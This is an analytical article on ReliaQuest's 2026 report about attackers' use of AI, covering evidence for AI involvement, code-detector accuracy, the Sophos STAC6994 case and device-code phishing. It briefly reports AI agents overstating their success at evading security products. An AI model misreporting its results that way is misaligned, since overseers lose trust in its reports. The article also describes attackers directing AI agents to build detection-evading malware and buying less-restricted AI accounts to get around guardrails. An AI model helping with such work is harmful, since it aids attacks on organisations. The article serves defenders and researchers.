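# ReliaQuest's 2026 study of how attackers use AI

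## What ReliaQuest published in June 2026

ReliaQuest, an American company that sells defences against cyberattacks, released *How Threat Actors Are Using AI in Real Attacks* on 23 June 2026. It is the third report in a yearly series on artificial intelligence (AI) in cybercrime. Its main finding is that AI makes familiar attacks cheaper to build, faster to scale and harder to spot. However, AI has not yet "fundamentally changed cyber intrusion tradecraft", meaning the methods and sequence of steps an attacker uses. An attacker is any person or group carrying out or preparing a cyberattack, though security companies tend to write "threat actor".

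Phishing illustrates ReliaQuest's point. It means deceiving people by message or web page into giving up access, data or money. A criminal who wanted to imitate a hotel-booking site used to need decent English and some skill at building web pages, and had to repeat much of the work for each new hotel. A language model can now do most of that work, but the fraud still depends on a traveller following a link and typing in a card number. ReliaQuest's explanation is that, for most attackers, adding AI to a method that already works costs less than building a new method around AI.

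### The company and its evidence

ReliaQuest is based in Tampa, Florida. Its GreyMatter platform gathers signals from a customer's security tools, investigates them and responds. The platform relies heavily on agentic AI, which uses tools to plan and carry out many steps with little human direction. ReliaQuest's company profile, *The AI Cybersecurity Company for Enterprises*, gives 2025 revenue of more than $400 million, a valuation above $3.4 billion and more than 1,000 customers. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Southwest Airlines and Campbell Soup among them.

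ReliaQuest sells protection against the attacks it describes. In the chapter on incidents, *How AI Is Used in Practice*, a list of GreyMatter features follows each group of cases, and in the report's summary ReliaQuest urges security teams to "fight AI with AI". This is a reason to read the claims about speed with some care, since speed is the argument for buying automated defence. It is less of a reason to doubt the claim that tradecraft has stayed the same, because a company selling AI defences would probably gain more from announcing a new kind of attack. Yet ReliaQuest tells customers in its chapter of advice, *Defend Against AI-Enabled Threats*, that they need no separate strategy for AI.

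Emily Jia, whom ReliaQuest names as the author, drew on incident response, which means investigating and stopping attacks on customers, and on dark-web research. The dark web is the set of sites reachable only through anonymising software, and some of them host forums where criminals trade tools and advice. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* covers the posts and advertisements its researchers read there. Most posters wanted to get more out of existing AI models and had little interest in building their own. Many complained about guardrails, meaning the training, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Guardrails are tightest on frontier models, the most capable ones, which users normally reach through the developer's own service. ReliaQuest sees a drift towards open-weight models, which anyone can download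 and run on their own machines.

ReliaQuest does not state how many incidents it reviewed, how its analysts chose them, or how many forums and posts they read. It also doesn't compare these incidents with similar attacks carried out without AI. Each case may be exactly as ReliaQuest describes it, but these gaps limit what readers can conclude. Without a total, they can't tell whether AI appeared in most of the year's incidents or only a few. If the analysts picked cases because the code looked machine-written, the collection will favour careless attackers, who leave such traces, and miss those who remove them. Without a comparison group, there is also no baseline for judging whether AI made attacks "faster".

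GreyMatter is a product for large organisations, so ReliaQuest's analysts probably see fraud against private individuals and small firms less often.

In its separate annual threat report, ReliaQuest (2026) put the average breakout time at 34 minutes, down from 48 a year earlier. Breakout time is the interval between an attacker's first access and the first move to another system. That average covers intrusions in general, and the AI report does not give an average breakout time for the attacks in which ReliaQuest suspects AI.

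### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a break-in to a computer network. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' behaviour under 15 goals. Readers need to know only five stages of an intrusion to follow ReliaQuest's cases.

The attacker first prepares by choosing a target, gathering information about it and assembling what the attack will need, such as web domains, fake pages and malicious programs. The attacker then gains first access by deceiving someone at the organisation or by exploiting a flaw in software reachable from the internet. This may give the attacker a password or an access token, which a service issues after sign-in and which lets its holder use the account without the password. On a web server, the attacker often gets a web shell, a small program for running commands there remotely.

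Attackers who have just broken into a network rarely know its layout, so they find out which account they control, what other systems it can reach and who the administrators are. Next they spread to other machines, often using passwords they have stolen along the way. Finally, they steal data or extort the victim, for example by copying confidential files, or by locking them and demanding a ransom. Throughout, they try to stay hidden and keep a way back in.

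ReliaQuest's cases involving SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, show the early part of this sequence. The attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw, uploaded a web shell to the server, and then ran the same exploratory commands in the same order on every machine they entered.

The report has six headings for the uses of AI that ReliaQuest saw. Placed on the sequence, they look like this:

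1. Phishing at industrial scale belongs to preparation and first access. In one campaign attackers produced thousands of pages imitating booking platforms and individual businesses, in order to collect payment-card details.
2. Faster production of malicious tools is preparation, although the tools do their work later. ReliaQuest found web shells and password-stealing code that it thinks AI helped to write. It also found code that attackers had padded with junk to defeat static analysis, which means judging a file by its contents without running it.
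3. Social-engineering polish helps with first access. Social engineering is manipulating people instead of machines, and the main example is ShinyHunters, an extortion group that typically telephones an employee and steers them to a convincing sign-in page.
4. Identity fabrication is also a route to first access, by way of the hiring process. North Korean workers use AI to build false professional identities and get remote jobs at Western companies.
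5. Initial-access acceleration covers two tricks. ClickFix persuades users to run a harmful command themselves by presenting it as a fix or a check. Device-code phishing gets someone to enter a code on a genuine sign-in page, which logs the attacker in to their account.
6. AI-branded tools as the lure are, again, a way to gain first access. Attackers disguised malware as installers and extensions for Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic.

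The headings overlap. Device-code phishing is a form of phishing but appears under the fifth heading, and Jia's own announcement names five areas of use instead of six. Not every case fits the description of a break-in. The booking fraud could end with a stolen card number and no intrusion into anyone's network, and the North Korean workers receive their access from the employer.

Nearly everything on the list happens before attackers get in or as they do. ReliaQuest acknowledges in its closing chapter, *Key Takeaways and What's Ahead*, that most of the AI use it tracks is "near the front end of the attack chain", although its press release (ReliaQuest, 2026) puts AI at the heart of attacks "at every step". There is little evidence of AI use in the later stages. ReliaQuest attributes the exploring in the SAP cases to ordinary automation. In the device-code cases, it reports signs of both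 automation and AI after the attackers got in, but doesn't separate the two.

Whether the tradecraft looks familiar depends partly on how finely it is sorted. None of the 15 goals in MITRE's catalogue is specific to AI, since attackers want to get in, look around and take things with or without it. But the catalogue also lists several hundred techniques under those goals, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October edition added some that involve AI. ReliaQuest's claim that the tradecraft is familiar is safest when applied to attackers' goals and the order of their steps.

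### AI as tool and AI as bait

ReliaQuest distinguishes two roles for AI in attacks. In most of its cases, attackers apparently used AI to write pages, code or scripts for phone calls. In the Claude-themed cases, they exploited demand for a popular AI product to lure victims, which they could have done without using AI themselves. ReliaQuest investigated two such campaigns in a single month, both aimed at software developers, who routinely install new programs by copying a command from a web page.

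The evidence that AI was bait also differs from the evidence that it was a tool. Anyone can see the brand name on a fake installation guide, but because nobody watched the attackers write their code, ReliaQuest infers that AI was a tool from fingerprints, which are traces in text, code or timing that suggest, but do not prove, that someone used AI. ReliaQuest's *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks* says that a single fingerprint "rarely proves" AI use. Any count of "AI attacks" that mixed the two roles would be hard to interpret, because the bait cases are evidence of demand for AI software and tell us little about what attackers can do with it.

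### The headline figures

ReliaQuest opens the report with a few numbers. The first four rows of the table come from incidents, and the prices from forum advertisements.

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Shortest gap observed between the upload of a web shell and the first exploratory command |
| 30–40 domains | Similar device-code phishing domains that attackers set up in parallel |
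| 6–8 hosts | Machines that received the same web shell within hours |
| Thousands of pages | Fake booking and business pages in one phishing campaign |
| $15–$50 a month | Subscription to a copycat of a defunct criminal chatbot |
| $140–$600 | AI account with fewer restrictions, of a kind meant for vetted security teams |
| $800 | Face-swap software for images and video, advertised as able to evade detection |
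| $1,500 to over $8,000 | AI tool built to order |

The incident figures are extremes or come from single campaigns, and none is an average. The 60-second figure, which people will probably repeat most, comes from one machine. ReliaQuest thinks that AI "possibly" helped to write the web shells in those incidents and that scripts handled the deployment and the first commands. The press release shortened this to AI-assisted web shells "deployed in just 60 seconds", and *AI makes cybercrime faster, cheaper & harder to spot* (Mitchell, 2026) repeated this looser version two days later. The 60 seconds ended at the first command on the same machine, so they aren't a breakout time, which ends when the attacker moves to another machine.

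The prices are what sellers asked, and do not show what buyers paid or whether the goods worked. ReliaQuest says it cannot fully verify the seller's claims about the restricted-access accounts.

### The series since 2024

The first report in the series, ReliaQuest's *3 Ways Cybercriminals Are Leveling Up with AI* (July 2024), described criminals using AI for phishing, deepfakes (artificial audio or video that imitates a real person) and writing simple scripts. As a test, ReliaQuest's researchers had a freely available chatbot with few restrictions write a phishing email, spent no more than two hours setting up the campaign and sent the email to about 1,000 people. According to the company's summary, *Introducing “AI-Powered Cybercrime” Report*, several recipients clicked the link and some handed over their credentials. Criminals' interest in AI was still modest by one measure, since the AI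 section of a prominent Russian-language forum ranked 37th in popularity out of 47 sections.

By mid-2025 the market for criminal AI services had grown. ReliaQuest's *The AI Tactics Behind the Latest Cyber Threats* described sellers who made deepfake videos to order, charging $100 for one minute and $500 for ten. It also described "new" criminal chatbots that were actually publicly available models sold under another name, sometimes at three times the price. In three months of customer incidents, 45% of initial access came from exploiting software flaws, with or without AI. One of the paper's headings attributed up to 45% of initial access to AI-driven exploitation, but the text below it said that AI's part could not be "definitively confirmed".

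In its 2026 report, ReliaQuest finds the core uses of AI largely unchanged but places AI "closer into the heart of the offensive workflow". This is a judgement by people who see a lot of incidents, and it may well be right. ReliaQuest hasn't measured the shift, because its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports have no common figure for AI use. In all three, it reaches much the same conclusion, that AI adds speed and scale without introducing new attack techniques.

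In 2025 ReliaQuest said that the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "are now automated", and gave the subject a chapter. In 2026 it leaves finding flaws with AI out of the six uses, without remarking on the change, and treats it mainly as something that more capable models could bring.

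## How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

Investigators usually arrive after an attack and have to infer whether the attacker used AI from evidence such as a phishing page, a script on a server or a log of the commands someone ran there. In its guide for defenders, ReliaQuest sorts the traces of AI in such evidence into five kinds of fingerprint: vocabulary, structure, formatting, code and context.

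### The five kinds of fingerprint

Language models often use words such as "seamless", "robust" and "delve". One such word is not evidence of AI use, but several look out of place in a ransom note, which criminals tend to keep short and blunt. Models write this way because their training favours fluent, complete and rather formal answers whatever the occasion.

AI writing also tends to have a repetitive structure, with sentences of even length, bullet points built alike, and one phrase pattern repeated down the page. A model writes by predicting what is likely to come next, and once a pattern has started, the most likely continuation is often more of it. ReliaQuest noticed this in a web shell whose comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores) were neat, uniform and explanatory in places where an attacker would be unlikely to write any.

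Attackers can leave formatting traces when they paste a chatbot's answer into a script. Chatbots use Markdown, a notation in which asterisks mark bold text and backticks mark code, and these symbols may be copied with the answer. Curly quotation marks in a command are another trace, since programmers type straight ones. ReliaQuest's guide often gives formatting traces more weight than style.

One sign of AI-written code is comments that explain what every line does but not why. Other signs are placeholder text left where a key should go, and a program written as a single file without the supporting files a real project would have. Models are trained on many tutorials, which explain code line by line, and a short request gives them no information about the surrounding project.

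Context is evidence that investigators can see only by looking at a whole page or campaign. For example, the fake booking sites combined polished English with Russian error messages, and nearly identical programs appeared at many victims within hours. AI makes translations and variants easy to produce, so attackers can make more of them than anyone would by hand.

ReliaQuest expects attackers to remove Markdown, curly quotes and overexplained comments first, which takes little more than a search-and-replace. Some formatting traces may disappear on their own because coding agents write directly to files, so nobody has to paste in their output. Disguising vocabulary and sentence rhythm takes a good editor or a request for plainer language. Contextual evidence is the hardest to hide, since an attacker can't conceal 40 near-identical programs without giving up the volume that made AI attractive.

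For that reason, ReliaQuest's guide gives context the most weight. Context is probably the most durable kind of evidence, but much of it is not very specific to AI. A short script can register 40 similar domains or copy one file to eight machines, and attackers did both long before language models existed, so the most durable traces are generally better evidence of automation than of AI. The guide also counts leftover chatbot refusals ("I cannot assist with that") as context. A refusal is direct evidence that a model was used, but an attacker can delete it in seconds.

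### How much a clue is worth

A clue is evidence of AI to the extent that it appears more often in AI-written material than in other material. Statisticians call the ratio of those two frequencies the likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of AI-written scripts and 30% of human-written scripts have tidy explanatory comments. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which is weak evidence because many people also comment their code neatly.

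ReliaQuest calls a script's reference to a nonexistent software library "one of the stronger single indicators" of AI use, and the reasoning is sound. A library is a ready-made collection of code that a program loads by name, and AI models sometimes generate plausible names for libraries that don't exist. A human programmer has usually installed the library and run the program, which would stop with an error if the library were missing. If 2% of AI-written scripts and only 0.1% of human-written ones contained such a reference, it would be 20 times as common in the AI-written scripts, though rare in both groups.

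Before treating a missing library as a sign of AI use, investigators need to rule out other explanations. The library may be private, its owner may have withdrawn it, or the attacker may have written it and the investigators failed to recover it. The absence of a false library name is almost no evidence that the attacker worked without AI, because anyone who tests the code, or an AI agent that runs its own programs, will find and fix the error.

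Google's analysts found a similar clue in a script that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a web administration tool. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) lists the evidence as teaching-style notes, textbook formatting and an invented CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 that rates a flaw's severity. The score is the most telling because organisations normally publish one when a flaw becomes known, and this flaw was not yet public. A human author would have had no score to copy and little reason to invent one. SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* says Google had "high confidence" that a language model wrote the script or helped with it. These clues concern only how the script was written, and CyberScoop reported that Google had yet to determine whether AI had also found the flaw.

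IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a malicious script from early 2026 whose comments called it "polymorphic", meaning able to rewrite itself, though it had no such ability. IBM took this as a strong indicator of AI, along with the heavy commenting and a function that nothing in the program used. But people who write malware exaggerate too, so the false claim is probably weaker evidence of AI than an invented library.

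Investigators rarely have one decisive clue, so they combine several weak ones. How much these strengthen the case depends on whether they are independent. In a hypothetical example, an investigator starts with a 30% belief (odds of 3 to 7) that AI helped to write a phishing page, then finds three clues on the page with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2.

- If the clues are independent, the investigator multiplies the odds by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. They become 36 to 7, a probability of about 84%.
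- If all three come from one template that the attacker copied, they amount to a single clue and count once, with a ratio of 3. The odds become 9 to 7, or about 56%.

The same page can therefore support either a fairly confident conclusion or a probability near 50%. The result also depends on the investigator's starting belief that the attacker used AI. If that were 10%, even three independent clues would raise it only to 57%.

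ReliaQuest has "high confidence" that AI helped with the device-code phishing pages, but several of the clues could have come from a single phishing kit, a ready-made package of pages and scripts, so they may not be independent evidence. Similarly, identical web shells on eight machines count as one piece of evidence about who wrote the code.

### How well software can tell

Researchers have tested software that detects AI-written code on ordinary programs, and found that it performs poorly when the code differs from its training data.

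In *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million samples of code, including code written by people, code written by 43 models, mixtures of the two, and AI code disguised as human work. They made some of the disguised samples by telling models to write like a human, and the rest by training models on pairs of human and AI answers to prefer the human style. GPTZero, a commercial detector better known for checking prose, caught 10% of the disguised samples and wrongly flagged 47% of the human-written code. It was almost five times as likely to flag human code as disguised AI code, so a flag on these samples would have been evidence that a person wrote the code.

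The larger version of the team's own detector, which was trained on disguised samples, caught 92% of the disguised samples in the test and wrongly flagged about 2% of human code. That is a likelihood ratio of about 46, probably far better than any of the stylistic clues above. However, the test used the same kinds of disguise as the training. When the team trained a smaller version only on general-purpose code and tested it on solutions to programming contests, its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.54. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) addresses a similar problem, that small edits can significantly reduce a detector's accuracy, and also proposes training on edited samples.

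*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) was a harder benchmark, with two million samples, 77 models and nine programming languages. The detectors averaged 0.63 when the language and purpose of the code were both familiar, 0.42 when the language was new, and 0.20 when the purpose was new. On the full test of telling human code from AI code, every detector the team had trained for the task scored below random guessing. This is partly because coding habits differ by field. Research code often has long explanatory comments and contest solutions have very few, so a detector trained on contest code can mistake a scientist's comments for AI output. Whenever all the detectors misclassified the same sample, they had labeled human code as AI.

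In a second test, detectors had to classify code as human, AI, mixed or disguised. The best detector correctly classified 76.7% of the human code, so it wrongly flagged nearly a quarter as involving AI. It also flagged 97% of the fully AI-written code. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4, which would raise the investigator's estimate in the earlier example from 30% to about 64%. The detector labelled 58% of the mixed samples as entirely AI-written. Attackers who use AI probably produce a lot of mixed code, so a detector like this would tend to overstate how much of it the AI wrote.

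Results can look much better on a narrower task. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025), for instance, reports high accuracy in using the structure of AI-written code in one language to identify which model wrote it.

None of these error rates applies directly to malware. Both large benchmarks exclude files shorter than six lines or longer than 300, whereas ReliaQuest's cases include a web shell of a few lines and a loader with thousands of lines of padding. Experienced analysts may well do better than the software because they can also examine the rest of the intrusion. In 2025 ReliaQuest wrote that spotting AI-generated scripts had become "second nature" to its researchers, but it has given no error rate for their judgments.

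Prose raises the same problem. A phishing email is short, so a detector has little text to analyze, and the sender can reword it. Standard attacks in tests of text detectors include paraphrasing and swapping synonyms. Orel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detectors were vulnerable to spoofing, where someone makes human writing look machine-generated.

### Sophos and the STAC6994 case

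The British security company Sophos concludes in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that proving AI use in an attack remains difficult. It says that in many incidents AI assistance leaves no sign in the data that security products record, and that AI probably plays a part in more attacks than any vendor can show.

Its main exception is a case it calls STAC6994. In May 2026 Sophos received alerts from a computer that an attacker had connected to a customer's network. The computer turned out to be where the attacker developed and tested malware. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes malicious scripts (many in Russian), a full record of code changes, and written instructions for a team of about a dozen AI agents. The agents ran through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. One used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and set the rules for the others, which tested malware, wrote documentation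 and set up virtual machines (simulated computers). One virtual machine ran Sophos's protection, another ran protection from its competitor CrowdStrike, and a third had neither, for comparison. The agents' instructions were to read articles by security researchers, pick out the techniques, reproduce them in the laboratory and report back.

The attacker ended up with nearly 80 modules for testing more than 70 ways to evade security software. Sophos estimates the agents did in days what would have taken a person weeks, and later linked the attacker to ransomware and data theft.

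Investigators did not have to infer the use of AI from indirect signs in this case, because the instructions to the agents were on the machine. Even so, AI played a smaller part than a first look might suggest. Sophos found that AI had written the scripts only "in part" and that people reviewed and directed the work. The agents reported almost universal success against the security products, but the recorded test results did not fully support this. The component that most resembled AI was a control panel that explored a victim's network and chose each next step from a fixed set of actions. An investigator who had seen only the panel's behaviour could easily have mistaken it for an autonomous AI agent.

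Sophos found no evidence of AI in the malware the attacker deployed. Without the attacker's workshop, a victim would have had only the finished programs and probably little sign of how the attacker made them.

Investigators sometimes have direct evidence of AI use. Sophos mentions leaked chats from The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, which confirmed that its members used AI. It also mentions LameHug, malware that requests commands from an online model while it runs, creating traffic that defenders can see. Such evidence is much stronger than a tidy code comment, but investigators can't count on getting it.

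### Missed users and miscounted ones

Counting AI-assisted attacks by the traces AI leaves produces both overcounts and undercounts. The count misses careful attackers, who test the code, strip the comments and rewrite odd phrases, leaving little to find. Others lose the traces without trying when they compile their code, which converts it from readable text into machine instructions. IBM notes that AI authorship is much harder to spot in compiled programs.

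This error can be large even for software developers, who mostly have no reason to hide their use of AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for signs of AI coding agents. Looking only for the accounts under which agents publish their work would have undercounted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by a factor of 30. The other signs were in messages attached to code changes, authors' names and configuration files. Criminals' use of AI could be easier or harder to detect, but the visible cases are probably not the majority.

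Investigators can make the opposite error with attackers who use templates and kits. Someone who buys a phishing kit gets its uniform code and generic names, but may never have used a chatbot. ReliaQuest acknowledges that some kits insert comments automatically and that unskilled attackers have always left awkward comments. If the seller used AI to write the kit, the code is evidence of the seller's AI use, not the buyer's. An investigator who treats every buyer as a separate AI user will count one person's use many times.

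Investigators occasionally find malware that does use AI but was not part of a real attack. Sophos notes that PromptLock, which the security company ESET discovered in August 2025, was later found to be most likely an academic proof of concept. It had initially looked like the first ransomware powered by AI.

The first error leaves out an unknown number of competent users and the second adds an unknown number of people who bought something ready-made, so there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Together they make the typical attacker who uses AI look clumsier than he or she probably is. They also make trends hard to read, because the number of visible cases will fall if attackers learn to remove traces of AI and rise if analysts look harder, regardless of actual use.

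### Headlines and body text

ReliaQuest mostly hedges its inferences about attackers' AI use in the report's chapters, but presents the figures in its summary without qualification. Its press release (ReliaQuest, 2026) makes even stronger claims.

| Where | Wording at the top | Wording in the body |
|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest, 2026 summary | An "AI-generated" web shell, 60 seconds from upload to first command | The code looked "possibly AI-assisted", and what followed was "clearly automated" |
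| ReliaQuest, 2026 summary | "AI-written" web shells on 6–8 machines | AI "may have reduced the effort" of writing them |
| ReliaQuest, 2026 summary | 30–40 domains set up "using AI" | The pattern "strongly suggests automated infrastructure generation" |
| ReliaQuest, 2026 press release | AI at the heart of attacks "at every step" | In the report's chapter on incidents, attackers use AI "not to replace the rest of the attack chain, but to feed it" |
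| ReliaQuest, 2025 report | AI-driven exploitation behind up to 45% of initial access | AI's role "can't be definitively confirmed" |

Every difference in the table makes the summary's claim stronger than the chapter's. The web-shell entries present a possibility as fact, which the summary could have avoided by adding the word "possibly". The entry on domains is worse because it replaces automation with AI, and the chapter's evidence is mainly of automation.

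The 2025 figure of 45% included flaws that attackers exploited without AI, so it could only be an upper limit on AI's share. ReliaQuest's key points nonetheless describe AI-powered bots as "fueling" up to 45% of access attempts.

Some figures count AI and automation together. When ReliaQuest (2026) announced its annual threat report in February, it said 80% of ransomware groups use AI, automation "or both". A group that used ordinary scripts and no language model would count, and ransomware groups have run such scripts for years, so the figure doesn't show how many use AI.

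Other companies also describe AI's role inconsistently. On the web page for its report, Sophos (2026) says the STAC6994 attacker used AI "to drive their operations", but in the subtitle of its technical account it says that "humans drove the workflow". The two descriptions differ on whether AI or humans were in charge, even though Sophos had unusually good evidence that AI was involved.

Some press coverage was as careful as the companies were. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* omitted the caveat about unchanged tradecraft from its headline but included it in the first sentence, and Help Net Security kept the word "likely" in its headline about the Google case.

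## Phishing pages and device-code sign-in fraud

ReliaQuest's report describes two kinds of large-scale phishing. In one, attackers imitated travel-booking sites to collect card numbers. In the other, they persuaded victims to approve the attackers' sign-ins to the victims' Microsoft accounts. The second is the better test of how much AI contributed because other companies have published a lot about it.

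### The booking-site campaign

Victims received an email with a link that redirected them to a copy of a well-known booking platform or of an individual business's site. ReliaQuest found thousands of these pages. Each combined a themed domain name with a short string of letters and digits, which the attackers probably used to track their targets. Victims entered their card details, and while the fake payment appeared to go through, a chat window showed messages from a supposed support agent.

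AI most plausibly wrote those chat messages, which were in polished but formulaic English with a lot of emojis and dashes. A language model could produce them in seconds. Victims weren't necessarily talking to a chatbot, because ReliaQuest describes automated messages that appeared during the payment, and a web page can display those using a fixed list of sentences and a timer.

The Russian remnants are harder to interpret. The excerpt that ReliaQuest published contains the Russian word for "error" in a line of code that the developer had switched off. ReliaQuest infers that a Russian speaker had a model write the English text. This is a reasonable guess, but a hired translator, older translation software, or text copied from the real booking sites that the attackers were imitating would leave the same mix of Russian and English.

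The code is weak evidence that AI helped write the page. ReliaQuest points to uniform blocks of code that exchange data between the page and the attackers' server. The labels in those blocks are standard in jQuery, a library web developers have used since 2006, and people were copying such blocks from its documentation long before chatbots could write them. ReliaQuest itself says the blocks suggest either a template or AI.

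The number of pages is the most striking part of the campaign, but it probably needed AI the least. Once attackers have one convincing page, a short script can make any number of copies with other hotels' names, logos and domains. AI would have saved them work in building and writing the first page and in translating any of the text.

### How device-code phishing works

Some devices have no convenient keyboard. A television app, for example, shows a short code, which the owner types into a web page on a phone or laptop. Once the owner signs in there, the television is logged in. Printers, meeting-room equipment and some programmers' tools use the same method.

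The weakness is that nothing ties the code to the person who types it in. Push Security, which sells security software for web browsers, points out that anyone can request a code from any machine without proving a connection to the organisation they want to enter. An attack goes like this:

1. The victim follows a link, usually in an email, to a page the attacker controls. It promises a document or a voicemail, for example.
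2. The attacker's server asks Microsoft for a code, as a television would, and the page displays it to the victim.
3. A button opens Microsoft's genuine sign-in page, where the victim enters the code and approves the request.
4. Microsoft issues access tokens to the machine that requested the code, which is the attacker's.

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a number sent to a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. It doesn't help against device-code fraud because the real user signs in and passes the check for the attacker. Microsoft notes that victims who are already signed in only have to paste the code and confirm.

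Passkeys are cryptographic keys that work only on the site they belong to, so they defeat imitation sign-in pages. Push Security says they don't stop this attack, because the sign-in page is real. But a May 2026 post by the security company Huntress includes passkeys in its advice on the subject. Push Security's reasoning seems right for this attack, although passkeys remain useful against other phishing.

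Changing the password may not remove an attacker who holds sign-in tokens. According to Huntress, one kind of token gives immediate access and expires after about an hour, while another, the refresh token, can be used to get new ones for up to 90 days. Some attackers also register their own device with the victim's organisation, which gives them a token that renews itself. Microsoft saw attackers do this within 10 minutes of getting in. In ReliaQuest's *The Jalisco Toolkit and AI-Powered Phishing Surge*, Dilgen and Vaughn describe attackers who registered more than five devices to one account, where one or two had been typical. Defenders have to cancel the tokens and remove every device the attacker registered.

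Microsoft accounts are the main target of device-code fraud, partly because Microsoft's device-code sign-in can give attackers more access than Google's. Google doesn't let apps reach Gmail or Calendar this way. Push Security says an attacker with a token for one Microsoft application can often exchange it for access to Outlook, Teams and file storage.

Researchers described the technique in 2020. Microsoft reported in *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) that a group it associates with Russian interests had apparently been using it since August 2024 against governments, charities and businesses. Attackers in those early campaigns sent the code in the message, and it expired after 15 minutes, so the attack failed if the recipient didn't use the code in time.

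Newer phishing pages request a code only when the victim arrives, so an email can work days after the attacker sent it. Microsoft credits this change and automation for a higher success rate but doesn't give the rate. Requesting a code on arrival is ordinary programming and needs no AI while the attack runs.

### The pages ReliaQuest examined

Since late March 2026, ReliaQuest has seen a sustained increase in device-code phishing in hospitality, manufacturing, health care, financial services and technology. The attackers set up groups of 30 to 40 similar domains at once, which is better evidence of automation than of AI.

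The page code contains motivational sayings in comments that visitors don't see, such as "Success is where preparation and opportunity meet." ReliaQuest calls them a strong sign of AI because models often add generic comments, but it also mentions that some phishing-kit builders insert comments automatically to make each page different.

The published excerpt fits the second explanation better. It contains only four sayings, and two are the same one about harder work bringing more luck. A script that picks at random from a list of famous quotations would repeat itself like that. A model could too, but it would normally write comments about the code, and these sayings are unrelated to it. The person who built the list may have asked a chatbot for it.

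ReliaQuest also found pages with conflicting designs, where one part resembled a security check and another a Microsoft voicemail notice. It says this is common both when attackers use AI-written snippets and when they assemble pages from several sources.

Push Security has better evidence from early versions of EvilTokens, the best-known kit for this kind of phishing. One comment in the page code described a "fixed" system for keeping out security scanners that "won't redirect real users". That reads like a coding assistant responding to a complaint that the previous version had turned victims away. The developers removed these comments from later versions, so anyone who examined only those versions would have missed them.

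### How large the increase was

Several companies have measured device-code phishing in different ways. Push Security counted pages. Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* compares attacks in two periods, and an earlier Huntress investigation counted victims in one wave. *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit* (Vekaria, Archa and colleagues, 2026), from the email-security company Mimecast, counts campaigns. *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (Ticong, 2026) reports Microsoft's total for one kit.

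| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Push Security | Phishing pages its researchers detected | Up 15-fold in 2026 by early March, and later 37.5-fold |
| Huntress | Device-code phishing attacks | Up 1,380% between July–December 2025 and January–April 2026 |
| Huntress | Organisations affected in one wave | 344 between 2 and 19 March 2026 |
| Vekaria and colleagues | Phishing campaigns | More than 50,000 from March to early May 2026 |
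| Ticong | Inboxes compromised through EvilTokens | More than 12,000, at 10,000 organisations, by September 2026 |

These companies all sell security products, but they have different customers and methods, and all of them saw a lot of this activity in the same few months. So the increase is almost certainly real, though its size is much less certain.

Push Security and Huntress give multiples without the underlying numbers. A 37.5-fold increase could mean that 2 pages became 75, or that 200 became 7,500. Push Security probably started from a low number, because it was tracking only one or two kits at the beginning of the year. Its researchers also learned to recognise more kits during the year, which would raise the number of pages they detected even if attackers were not making more pages.

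The Huntress figure compares a six-month period with a later four-month period. An increase of 1,380% means 14.8 times as many. The monthly rate rose to about 22 times its earlier level if Huntress compared totals, or to 14.8 times if it had already adjusted for the different lengths of the periods.

Other companies have applied both figures too broadly. Dilgen and Vaughn describe the 1,380% increase as one in "phishing activity", omitting "device code". Okta's *Device code phishing* reports Push Security's 15-fold increase in pages as a 15-fold increase in attacks on Microsoft 365 users.

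Device-code phishing was a small category that grew very fast, while phishing as a whole declined slightly. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), the company detected 2.7 billion phishing emails in April 2026 and 2.4 billion in June.

The growth was also uneven. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* (2026) describes a second wave that began on 13 April, after the first had tapered off, and came from a different hosting company. That company's machines produced 113 successful logins in 48 hours in April, but only 26 critical incidents between 3 and 27 July.

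### No two messages alike

Huntress found no identical phishing messages in the March wave, and this has become one of the main arguments that AI drove it. Huntress called its analysis initial, and its table of message types covers about 53 examples, fewer than one for every six victim organisations. Forty-seven of the examples used either a construction company's bid or a document to sign or view as the pretext.

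In March, Huntress concluded that the attackers were using "automation or AI". Its later report presents the same finding as an example of attackers using AI, and Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) says the finding suggests that they used generative AI. Both leave out the possibility of ordinary automation, although Huntress's public account gives no new evidence against it.

Automation can make every message different. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft observed a fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script filled in a different recipient, executive's name and tracking number for each message. Microsoft reports no sign of AI in the campaign. Messages that differ only in such details would still pass Huntress's test, which checks for exact duplicates, so how messages differ matters more than how many distinct ones there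 are.

Some evidence that attackers used AI is more direct. EvilTokens' sellers advertised AI features for tailoring messages and getting them past email filters. Microsoft says in its April account that attackers used generative AI to write emails suited to the victim's job, for example about invoices or manufacturing work, but doesn't explain how its analysts established this.

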